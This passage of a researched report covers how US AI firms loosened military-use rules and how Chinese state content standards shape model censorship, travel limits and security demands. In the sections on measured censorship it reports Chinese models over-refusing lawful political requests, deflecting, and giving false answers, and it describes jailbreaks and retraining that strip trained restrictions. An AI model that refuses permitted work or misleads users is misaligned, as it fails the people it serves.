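OpenAI developed the new position over the rest of the year. In October 2024 the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, and OpenAI (2024) published its own approach on the same day. Its product policy and national security teams would lead a formal process to check each proposed use against the company's policies and values. OpenAI repeated that nobody could use its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. It no longer mentioned communications surveillance, but it did rule out infringing "basic rights". Its intended uses were mostly mild, such as translation, logistics and the study of civilian harm.

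Six weeks later, on 4 December, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), the project would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats to help soldiers detect and respond to them in real time. The companies presented the partnership as protection for American and allied troops. In their release, reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), they also cited the "accelerating race" with China.

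OpenAI's case for the deal rested on the fact that shooting down an unmanned drone injures nobody. The deal still fit poorly with the company's written rules, because a drone is property and OpenAI's summary of its policy six weeks earlier had forbidden destroying property. The release also included "legacy manned platforms" in its description of the threat, though it limited the partnership's focus to counter-drone systems. Software that helps choose targets for an air defence battery is close to what Suchman had described eleven months earlier.

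The OpenAI policy that took effect on 20 November 2026 still bans developing or using weapons, and now also bans procuring them. It forbids use for national security purposes "without our review and approval", and OpenAI can grant chosen partners exceptions to some restrictions, so customers have to ask OpenAI what is allowed.

### Meta and Anthropic: exceptions for chosen customers

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can download and run them. Its acceptable use policy for the models forbade military, warfare and espionage uses. On 4 November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that Llama would be available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Meta kept the general ban and made an exception for these customers. Clegg argued that the United States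 and other democracies had an interest in American open models doing better than Chinese ones.

Reuters had reported three days earlier that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta replied that this breached its policy, but it could do nothing about the copies they had already downloaded. The ban therefore restrained mainly those willing to obey it, including American contractors, which is a reasonable argument for the exception. It also suggests that a usage policy can't keep an open model from an army that wants it.

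Anthropic's general usage policy forbade, among other things, designing or using weapons, domestic surveillance, censorship and malicious cyber operations. In June 2024 the company announced that contracts with carefully selected government agencies could permit legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as work to fight human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warn of military activity early enough for diplomacy to work. The other restrictions still applied to these agencies. Readers could see from the announcement what had changed and what hadn't, which was not true of OpenAI's revision that January or Google's a year later.

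On 7 November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, on Amazon servers accredited for information up to the Secret level. The arrangement gave Anthropic a quick route into classified work because Palantir already had the customers and accreditation. It also put two other companies between Anthropic and the model's users.

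### Why the companies changed their rules

When the companies made these changes, no official had publicly threatened them over their usage rules. Google had faced public criticism in March 2019, when General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that the company's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. President Trump repeated the charge within days, but Google kept its pledge for almost six more years. Between 2023 and early 2025, the government mostly offered the companies its business.

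In early 2023, the CIA's director of AI and a Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI both spoke of wanting to use tools like ChatGPT. Government demand doesn't explain the timing of the policy changes by itself, since OpenAI kept its ban for most of another year, and in November 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks still said that most commercial offerings were not "technically mature enough" to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. The White House memorandum of October 2024 fits the dates better. Meta's exception followed it by 11 days, Anthropic's deal with Palantir by 14 days, and the Anduril partnership by less than six weeks. The companies must have begun negotiating before the memorandum came out, but it probably made the announcements easier. It cannot explain the changes that OpenAI made in January and Anthropic made in June, which came before it.

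Within about a week of OpenAI deleting its ban on military work, Palazzolo judged in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change could open up a lucrative defence market. *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Fortune, 2024) reported that the company was courting the military directly by October. The sums were still small. The government contracts that Fortune described ranged from $4 million to $60 million and did not name OpenAI, whose annual revenue was already in the billions. The Pentagon did not make awards of up to $200 million each to four AI companies until July 2025. If money was the motive, the companies were seeking a place in a future market, which is a normal business aim but a poor public justification.

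Competition with China became a standard public reason only in late 2024. Clegg gave it in November, OpenAI and Anduril gave it in December, and Google put it more vaguely in February 2025, two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that startled the American industry. OpenAI had not mentioned China when it explained the January 2024 deletion. Concern about China had led Robert Work to start Maven in 2017, and Google responded to Maven by adopting a ban. The rivalry may have persuaded some executives, but they could have cited it throughout and did so once they had decided to sell.

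Some of the companies may have changed their minds. Amodei argued in an October 2024 essay that democracies should secure a lead in powerful AI, including its military uses, before offering to share the benefits more widely. Anthropic's exceptions were consistent with that view, and the company published the limits it was keeping even though it would lose customers over them. OpenAI's wish to help defend open-source software also looks sincere. But companies are usually willing to argue for a sincere change, and OpenAI made its most important change without announcing it.

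Employee departures explain why Google adopted its pledge much better than why it dropped it. In 2018 skilled machine-learning staff were scarce, and the signers of the Maven letter warned about the company's ability to compete for talent. By 2024 employees had less leverage. Google dismissed dozens of them that April after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind then signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but Google kept the contracts. OpenAI dropped its ban four months before the well-known resignations of its safety researchers began in May 2024, so the resignations can't have caused the ban's removal. According to press reports, some OpenAI employees objected internally to the Anduril deal, but the company went ahead.

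The dates best fit the explanation that companies expecting to sell to the government removed or relaxed the rules that stood in the way, at a time when their employees could no longer do much to deter them. On this account, officials had little need to threaten anyone.

| Company | Old rule | New rule | Date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No harm to others, with "develop or use weapons" as an example | 10 January 2024 | Clearer, universal principles; room for national security work such as DARPA's |
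| Anthropic | The general usage policy, with bans on weapons and domestic surveillance, for every customer | The same bans, but selected agencies may analyse foreign intelligence | June 2024 | Beneficial uses by carefully selected agencies |
| Meta | No military, warfare or espionage uses of Llama | The same ban, with an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors | 4 November 2024 | American open models should do better than Chinese ones |
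| Google | No weapons, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No ban on either; benefits must substantially outweigh risks | 4 February 2025 | Global competition; democracies should lead; AI is now a general-purpose technology |

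## Since 2023: how Chinese developers build state content rules into their models

American developers wrote their own limits on military work and later removed or loosened them. Chinese developers had few rules of their own on political content. The state listed what a chatbot must not produce before most of them had released one, and a company must show that its model complies with the list before the public can use it. The government has published these requirements in unusual detail, including sample sizes and pass marks, so outside researchers can check how companies have met them.

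### The rules and Beijing's reasons for them

Seven Chinese central government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) on 10 July, and the measures took effect on 15 August. Article 4 requires generative AI services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve virtues, which includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, and content that is obscene or false. The article defines none of these terms.

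Article 9 of the Measures holds the company that provides the service responsible, as the producer, for whatever its model writes. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop the output, correct the model (for instance by further training), and report the matter to the authorities. It must also explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask. If it refuses to make corrections, it can lose the right to operate the service. The Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

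Any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms with the regulator before launch. This requirement covers almost every public chatbot. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the procedure as government approval before release and cites the regulator's count of 238 services that completed it in 2024.

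The Measures do not explain how to pass the assessment. That guidance came in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003 from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. A provider could assess itself or hire an outside firm, and then submitted a report with its filing. The company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for the legal review all had to sign a self-assessment. A company could admit that it did not meet a requirement if it explained why and attached a plan for meeting it later.

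The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard, took over from this document when it came into force on 1 November 2025. It keeps most of the same numbers but omits two clauses from 2024, which required providers to build only on foundation models that had completed the filing and barred them from training on information that China blocks. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax all helped to draft the new text, alongside a research institute of the police ministry. The drafters have not published who asked for which change. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but its introduction lists filing as one of its uses, so a company that ignored it would probably have to satisfy the regulator in some other way.

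Two further sets of rules concern the form of the service more than its politics. Since 1 September 2025, a mandatory standard has required providers to mark AI-generated content with visible labels and hidden data in the file, according to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions. Rules on human-like services took effect on 15 July 2026. Just Security explained that they cover products that imitate a person's character and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, and exempt ordinary customer service and question-answering tools. Article 8 of these rules bans content that encourages self-harm or suicide, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*.

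Beijing gives much the same reasons for each set of rules. It says the 2023 Measures are meant to promote the "healthy development" of generative AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and companies. It also promises equal emphasis on development and security, and "tolerant and cautious" regulation. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) adds users' emotional dependence on the products as a reason for the 2026 rules.

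Some of this case is strong. Much of the 2025 standard would look ordinary in Europe, including the clauses on consent for personal data, discrimination, copyright and minors. The 2024 document also included an instruction for providers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons. China already holds internet platforms responsible for what their users post, so it is consistent to hold a company responsible for what its own model writes. But a ban on harming the nation's image protects officials from embarrassment as easily as it protects the public from harm, and neither the Measures nor the standard contains a test to tell the two apart.

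### How a developer complies, step by step

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of socialist values, nine are kinds of discrimination, and the rest concern commercial offences, other people's rights, and accuracy in sensitive fields such as medicine.

A developer starts with its training data. It samples each source before collecting from it, and must leave out any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples again after collection, then filters everything it has kept using keywords, classifiers (models that sort text into categories) and manual checks. It may use foreign data in a "reasonable" combination with domestic data.

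The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, with at least 200 for each of the eight socialist-values risks, and the developer should update it every week. The standard contains no keywords, so each company has to decide for itself which names, dates and slogans to include.

In the next stage, safety training, workers label examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers, and a second person reviews every label. The developer then fine-tunes the model, meaning it trains the model further on this narrower material. The standard also suggests collecting questions that provoke risky answers and using them to improve the model.

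The developer then writes its own test. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One of these holds questions the model should refuse. The other holds questions it should not refuse, on subjects that must include China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs". A model that refused every question about China would therefore fail, because it has to give acceptable answers on subjects such as the political system.

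With the smallest samples that the standard allows, the pass marks work out as follows:

| Check | Sample | Pass mark | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable | 160 items |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | 98% acceptable | 2% of the sample |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 answers |
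| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 answers |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused | 15 refused |

Suppose a developer tests a new chatbot with the four checks on its answers. Staff review its answers to 1,000 questions from the main bank and find that 100 incite separatism, insult an ethnic group, leak a trade secret or pose some other listed risk. The model passes that check. It can also give 100 unacceptable answers in the software check, answer 15 questions it should have refused, and refuse 15 it should have answered, and still pass all four. If the samples do not overlap, that makes 230 failures in 2,600 questions.

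The 90 percent pass mark applies to all the risks together. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes only the minimum of 400 on socialist values, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 200 of them. A model could fail half of those and still reach 90 percent if it answered everything else acceptably, though it would probably then fail the refusal test, which has a much smaller margin. Besides this self-assessment, the company has to pass the regulator's own checks, and the official pass mark for those is not public. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment account of CAC teams that audited models with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions.

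Once the service is running, the developer must screen what users type with keywords, classifiers and other tools. The 2024 document called for measures such as suspending users after three illegal or unhealthy inputs in a row, or five in a day. Under the 2025 standard, the developer sets the limit itself and announces it. It must also employ monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service. For models that run on a phone or other device, it must supply a keyword filter that updates whenever the device goes online.

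### What researchers have measured

In the most careful peer-reviewed comparison, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five non-Chinese models, 100 times each. The questions came from events that China had censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The non-Chinese models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time.

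The Chinese models also gave more false answers, though the pattern was less consistent across models. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models. Baichuan and ChatGLM were within that range, at about 8 percent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. This kind of answer is worse than a refusal because a reader who did not know the name would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

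Differences in training data and customers could also explain the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Pan and Xu found that the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. They also found that asking in English instead of Chinese changed a model's refusal rate by much less than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. These checks make regulation the most likely main cause, but the study compares models at particular moments and, as Pan and Xu acknowledge, cannot prove that regulation caused the gap.

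In September 2025, the US standards institute NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, in which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. The political part used 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, and counted how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones, though the absolute figures were modest. DeepSeek V3.1 matched such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

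The institute had an interest in the result. President Trump had ordered the evaluation in his AI plan, and the Commerce Secretary used it to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". That is no reason to doubt the direction of the finding, which agrees with Pan and Xu's, but the American government chose which narratives counted as misleading. NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* examined a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. The model agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The institute had enlarged its set of questions by then, so these scores do not show that Kimi is worse than DeepSeek V3.1.

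Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, a preprint from September 2026, tested newer models with a cleverer design. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, and the American ones came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In English they refused at these rates:

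| Models | Request set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0% | 0.3% |

Kimi supplied a plan when a user asked for help with a petition in a Canadian city, but it declined and pointed to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

Chinese models refused 60 percent of requests to organise people and 33 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. Even when the organising was in support of the government, they refused 54 percent of requests. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might bring people together.

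Liu and colleagues also tested whether the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was wider for harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, than for comparably harmful nonpolitical requests. It was wider by 18 percentage points, but with only eight models that could easily be chance. The extra gap also vanished when they left out two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini. This test does not establish that Chinese models are especially likely to refuse political requests in general. There is firmer evidence that they avoid particular facts about China and particular kinds of action in China. American models were also more cautious about China than about other places, but the experiment could not identify why.

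Their method has weak points. AI systems coded the answers, although their coding agreed closely with human reviewers' coding on a sample of 480. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and foreign countries shrank by 42 percentage points, partly because the models deflected more. Vague or heavily qualified answers made up 23 percent of the total in Chinese and 2 percent in English. Counting them as refusals widened the gap again, though not to its size in English.

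One would expect a standard that penalizes refusals on a list of Chinese subjects to encourage deflection. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar shift in models that interpret images. Studies that count only refusals will increasingly underestimate the censorship.

### Censorship in the weights and censorship in the service

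Chinese developers can train a model to decline to answer or to recite the official line, which builds the censorship into its weights. They can also run filters on their own servers. The standard requires both. Its 90 percent pass mark applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a developer can't reach it by adding filters to an unrestrained model.

Filters are sometimes easy to spot. Alibaba's service for Qwen can return an error message about failed data inspection instead of an answer. In January 2025, people using DeepSeek's own app saw it begin answers on sensitive subjects and then erase them, which the model itself can't do once it has sent the text. Liu and colleagues counted such blocks as refusals, so their figures combine censorship by filters with censorship by the model itself, and they acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the two.

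The distinction between filters and training matters because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models. Someone who runs a downloaded copy in Berlin or São Paulo does not get the filters, and the Measures impose no duty on a service that does not address the mainland public. But the copy keeps the effects of its training. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's R1 model, collected more than 10,000 prompts that the model censored. It also found that the censorship passed, imperfectly, into smaller models that developers had trained to imitate R1. A company abroad could therefore end up with some of Beijing's limits by using one of these smaller models, even if it never used R1.

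Trained censorship is fairly easy to bypass, however. A simple change to the prompt defeated most of it in R1. When Liu and colleagues used software to rephrase requests that the Chinese models had refused in English, they got the content 74.5 percent of the time. The weakness extends beyond political content. The US standards institute found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a prompt to defeat a model's restrictions. The American models complied with 8 percent.

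Retraining goes further. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained to answer the questions DeepSeek's version avoided. Most people who download a model will not retrain it, so they use it as its developer trained it. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025.

### How much the state compels and how much companies anticipate

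The state requires developers to censor their models. A developer can't lawfully launch a public chatbot without completing the filing, and the regulator checks compliance after launch. Between April and July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". According to its public report, which Pan and Xu quote, Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources, and companies such as 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. The report named Baichuan even though its 2023 model had refused more questions than any other model Pan and Xu tested.

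ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's comparison that came from before the Measures took effect. This is some further evidence that the Measures increased refusals, but ChatGLM's university origins may explain its openness just as well, and one model is too few to settle the matter.

Companies are more responsible than officials for the breadth of the censorship. Officials supply categories, and each company turns them into words, questions and refusals. A subversive answer can bring an order to suspend the service, while unnecessary refusals do little more than irritate users, as long as they stay within the 5 percent allowed on the company's own list of questions. As these incentives would suggest, Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused 42 percent of requests that criticised the government without organising anybody. Yet when asked to classify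 such requests, three of the four models correctly recognised them as harmless in this respect 95 percent of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify some of them at all.

Anticipation is probably the best explanation for this excess, but outsiders can't rule out two others. General safety training may make a model avoid anything that resembles trouble, and decades of censorship have removed many subjects from the Chinese text used to train models. Neither explains well why a model would help with a petition in Canada but refuse the same petition in China. Only the companies' internal training instructions would settle the question, and none of the four has published them.

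Companies also differ in how far they apply the rules outside China, where the Measures do not require it. Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but hardly at all in Spanish or Arabic. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and found that the Chinese models split into those made for domestic users and those made for international users. Developers seem to follow the rules for the home market and relax them elsewhere. DeepSeek's R1 kept more of its censorship abroad, perhaps because training a separate model for foreign users costs money.

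There is no public record of a Chinese developer refusing the content rules, delaying compliance in protest or challenging them in court. A company that refused would lose the home market, where it has few foreign rivals because Beijing has kept ChatGPT out. Some developers may still be deliberately lenient. Pan and Xu found refusal rates ranging from 10 to 60 percent, which shows that companies have room to choose, and a developer that publishes weights with easily removable censorship has met the requirement at home while leaving foreigners free to undo it. But the same facts fit a company that trained its model in a hurry. A developer that complied as little as it dared would have good reason to keep quiet about it, so outsiders could not easily tell the two apart.

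## 2023 to 2026: Chinese AI companies and the state's security demands

The Chinese government publishes its content rules in detail, including the pass marks, but it discloses much less about its other demands on AI companies. These concern users' data, engineers' travel, the choice of chips, foreign ownership and work for the army. A few rest on published law, but outsiders know of most of the others only through reporters' unnamed sources.

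### The duty to help the security services

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of June 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law". Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that help. China's earlier counterespionage law, by contrast, mainly obliged companies to prevent spying, according to an analysis in Lawfare, an American legal publication.

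The Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to give technical help to the police and the state security agencies. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when those agencies collect data to protect national security or investigate crime. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' data in China, so these duties plausibly apply to what someone in Paris types into its app.

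Lawyers disagree about how far the laws can compel a company. In 2018 Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, gave American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that no Chinese law let the state order Huawei to plant back doors in its products. The words "according to law" offer some support for a narrow reading. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues instead that the Communist Party had announced it would compel companies to steal secrets. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied to Zhong Lun in 2019 that the statutes hardly matter, because a Chinese company could not in practice resist a serious demand from the party.

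Clarke's argument is the most persuasive of these, and it fits the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, which describes the 2017 law as partly codifying existing practice. But the argument is about the state's power over companies, and nobody has published a case of an AI company receiving an Article 7 request. Such a request would presumably be secret, as the American directives to Yahoo were.

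When several governments banned DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, China's foreign ministry replied that Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally and never would. The reply did not cover demands that Chinese law allows.

### Travel limits on AI staff

The state has tightened its control over where AI specialists may go in at least four steps.

| When | Measure | People covered | How outsiders know |
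|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Advice to avoid visiting the United States | Leading AI founders and researchers | Wall Street Journal report |
| By May 2026 | Official approval before travelling abroad | Selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek | Bloomberg, unnamed sources |
| 15 September 2026 | Power to bar people from leaving China | Citizens who break export-control or technology-trade rules and may endanger industrial or technological security | Published regulation |
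| By late September 2026 | Official approval for relatives' trips | Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives | Bloomberg, unnamed sources |

State-owned companies have long held their senior executives' passports. According to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, officials now also add people at private firms to a list based on how much they think each person matters to the country. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg. The reports are detailed and consistent, but no official document describing the list has appeared.

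In July, the State Council (2026), China's cabinet, issued a regulation that Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, read as requiring an actual violation. On their reading, officials could not use it to stop someone merely for working at DeepSeek. If they are right, the approval list that Bloomberg described must rest on some other authority.

The regulation gives travellers some protection. Officials must normally tell anyone barred from leaving, in writing, why they were barred and how to seek redress. Officials may skip this where notice could affect national security, which will often be a concern with bans under the technology clause. The clause also sets no maximum length for a ban. TIMEWELL (2026), a company blog and so a weak source, had found no reported use of the power by 6 November.

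Beijing's reason for the travel limits is understandable, as American companies were offering star researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age (*China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*) that it was "hardly surprising" that China wanted to keep its talent. He joked that researchers who had returned to China might have made "one way journeys". The policy may drive away some of the people it is meant to keep, because engineers who expect to need permission for every conference have a reason to leave early.

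### Manus: a sale that Beijing reversed

The Manus case is the best documented, because the government announced its decision and the companies had to carry it out where their customers could see it. Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and performs tasks such as market research. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, is not a frontier developer, but the case shows how Beijing treats AI companies that try to leave China.

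Engineers in Beijing built the early version of Manus at a company founded in 2022. The founders set up a Singapore company around 2023 and moved their headquarters and core team to Singapore in mid-2025. On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta, and the press put the price at $2 billion or more. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, announced that its foreign investment review office had prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) described the announcement as a one-line statement.

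An American company had bought a Singaporean one, so China's authority over the sale was not obvious. The NDRC gave no reasons. Chambers' *Offshore Shell Onshore Roots Jurisdiction in the Meta Manus Transaction*, written from the viewpoint of a Chinese disputes lawyer, reconstructs the likely argument in three steps:

1. The research began in China, which gave regulators a connection to the product.
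2. The regulators prohibited the purchase of the "Manus project", and so could treat the research, the move to Singapore and the sale as one continuous matter.
3. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment made in China "directly or indirectly", which could include buying a Chinese project through a foreign company.

The argument is stronger if much of the work was still being done in China, but accounts differ on whether it was. Manus said in December 2025 that its 105 employees were in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* cites a New York Times report that Manus's development teams were in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the sale.

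In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026) infers that regulators feared losing agent technology, data and skilled engineers to an American rival, and saw the Singapore move as an attempt to escape Chinese rules. These are ordinary concerns for a government that reviews foreign takeovers. But the order was unusually disruptive because Meta had already closed the deal and begun using the technology in its products.

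The authorities also put pressure on the founders personally, though it is unclear how much. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two co-founders from leaving China during the review. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised the men not to travel but had not formally banned them from doing so. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it knew nothing of the matter. Both men attended a product launch in Singapore in September, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*.

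Manus complied, and in August it told users that it was separating from Meta to meet "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". Early investors including Tencent had planned to buy the company back, and The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In October it raised more than $500 million at a reported value of $4 billion, twice what Meta had agreed to pay. By then it was hiring a team to build products for the Chinese market, which it had abandoned a year earlier.

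Beijing is extending its control from the sale of companies to the release of models. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. Until then, companies had largely decided for themselves whether to publish their models' weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a state-affiliated account said foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but the controls would cover transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad. The account added that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release their models openly and license them overseas.

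### Chips and state shareholdings

Beijing's pressure over chips conflicts with the companies' own preferences. American export controls limit which Nvidia processors they can buy, and Chinese officials have discouraged them from buying some that Washington allows. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration publicly summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. In September the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip.

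The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. According to the report, the training failed repeatedly, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training while using Huawei's to run the model. DeepSeek has not confirmed this.

The pressure has limits. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had conditionally approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip by several large companies, including DeepSeek. By May President Trump was complaining that China had broadly refused to let its companies buy the chip because "they want to develop their own". Chinese chip makers held 41 percent of the domestic AI accelerator market, according to the research firm IDC's figures in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. American export controls also helped them win that share, so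 it isn't due to Beijing's pressure alone.

Company records give firmer evidence about state shareholdings. In 2021 a state-backed entity took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint a director. ByteDance said the stake had no bearing on its business outside China. In March 2025 investment arms of three Chinese cities put about 1.8 billion yuan, roughly $250 million, into Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models. A board seat gives officials a direct view of decisions. City investment is weaker evidence of control than a board seat, because Chinese cities compete to attract promising companies and may mainly want jobs and a return. Public ownership is also not unique to China, since the US government took about a tenth of Intel in August 2025.

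### Chinese models in the army

The evidence that China's armed forces use Chinese models is strong. Reuters reported in October 2025 that army bodies had mentioned DeepSeek in a dozen tenders that year, and Alibaba's Qwen in one. The state arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle it said ran on DeepSeek. Reuters could not confirm whether all the products it found had been built.

Such records rarely show that the developer took part. A military unit can download open weights and install them on its own computers, or pay a contractor to do so, without the developer knowing. A hospital run by the People's Liberation Army said in 2025 that it had installed the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek built its published model of that size by further training Meta's Llama, so if a download proved cooperation, the installation would implicate Meta as well.

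A company that serves the army under contract takes payment, knows its customer and can adapt the model or send engineers. Evidence of such a contract would include an award notice naming the developer, a record of payment or a support agreement. American officials say they have such evidence against several companies, but they have published little of it.

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters anonymously that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said that procurement records for the army and its suppliers mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times, a count Reuters could not verify. The army and its suppliers could have downloaded DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement. The official also said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to army research institutions,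 which would have required its involvement, but gave no documents to support this. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the company, saying that Zhipu's research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The listing is an official finding, but the department did not publish the facts behind it.

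In November 2025, the Financial Times described a White House memorandum alleging that Alibaba gave the Chinese army access to customer data and helped it target the United States. The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called them "complete nonsense". China's embassy in Washington also rejected them.

The licence for DeepSeek's earlier models forbade military use "in any way". In January 2025 the company released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that allows use for any purpose. DeepSeek presented the change as a benefit to developers and businesses. There is no evidence that the state asked for the change, or that DeepSeek had ever tried to enforce the ban against the army. Like Meta's rule for Llama, the ban could not have stopped a military unit that already had the weights.

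### How the pressure compares with Washington's

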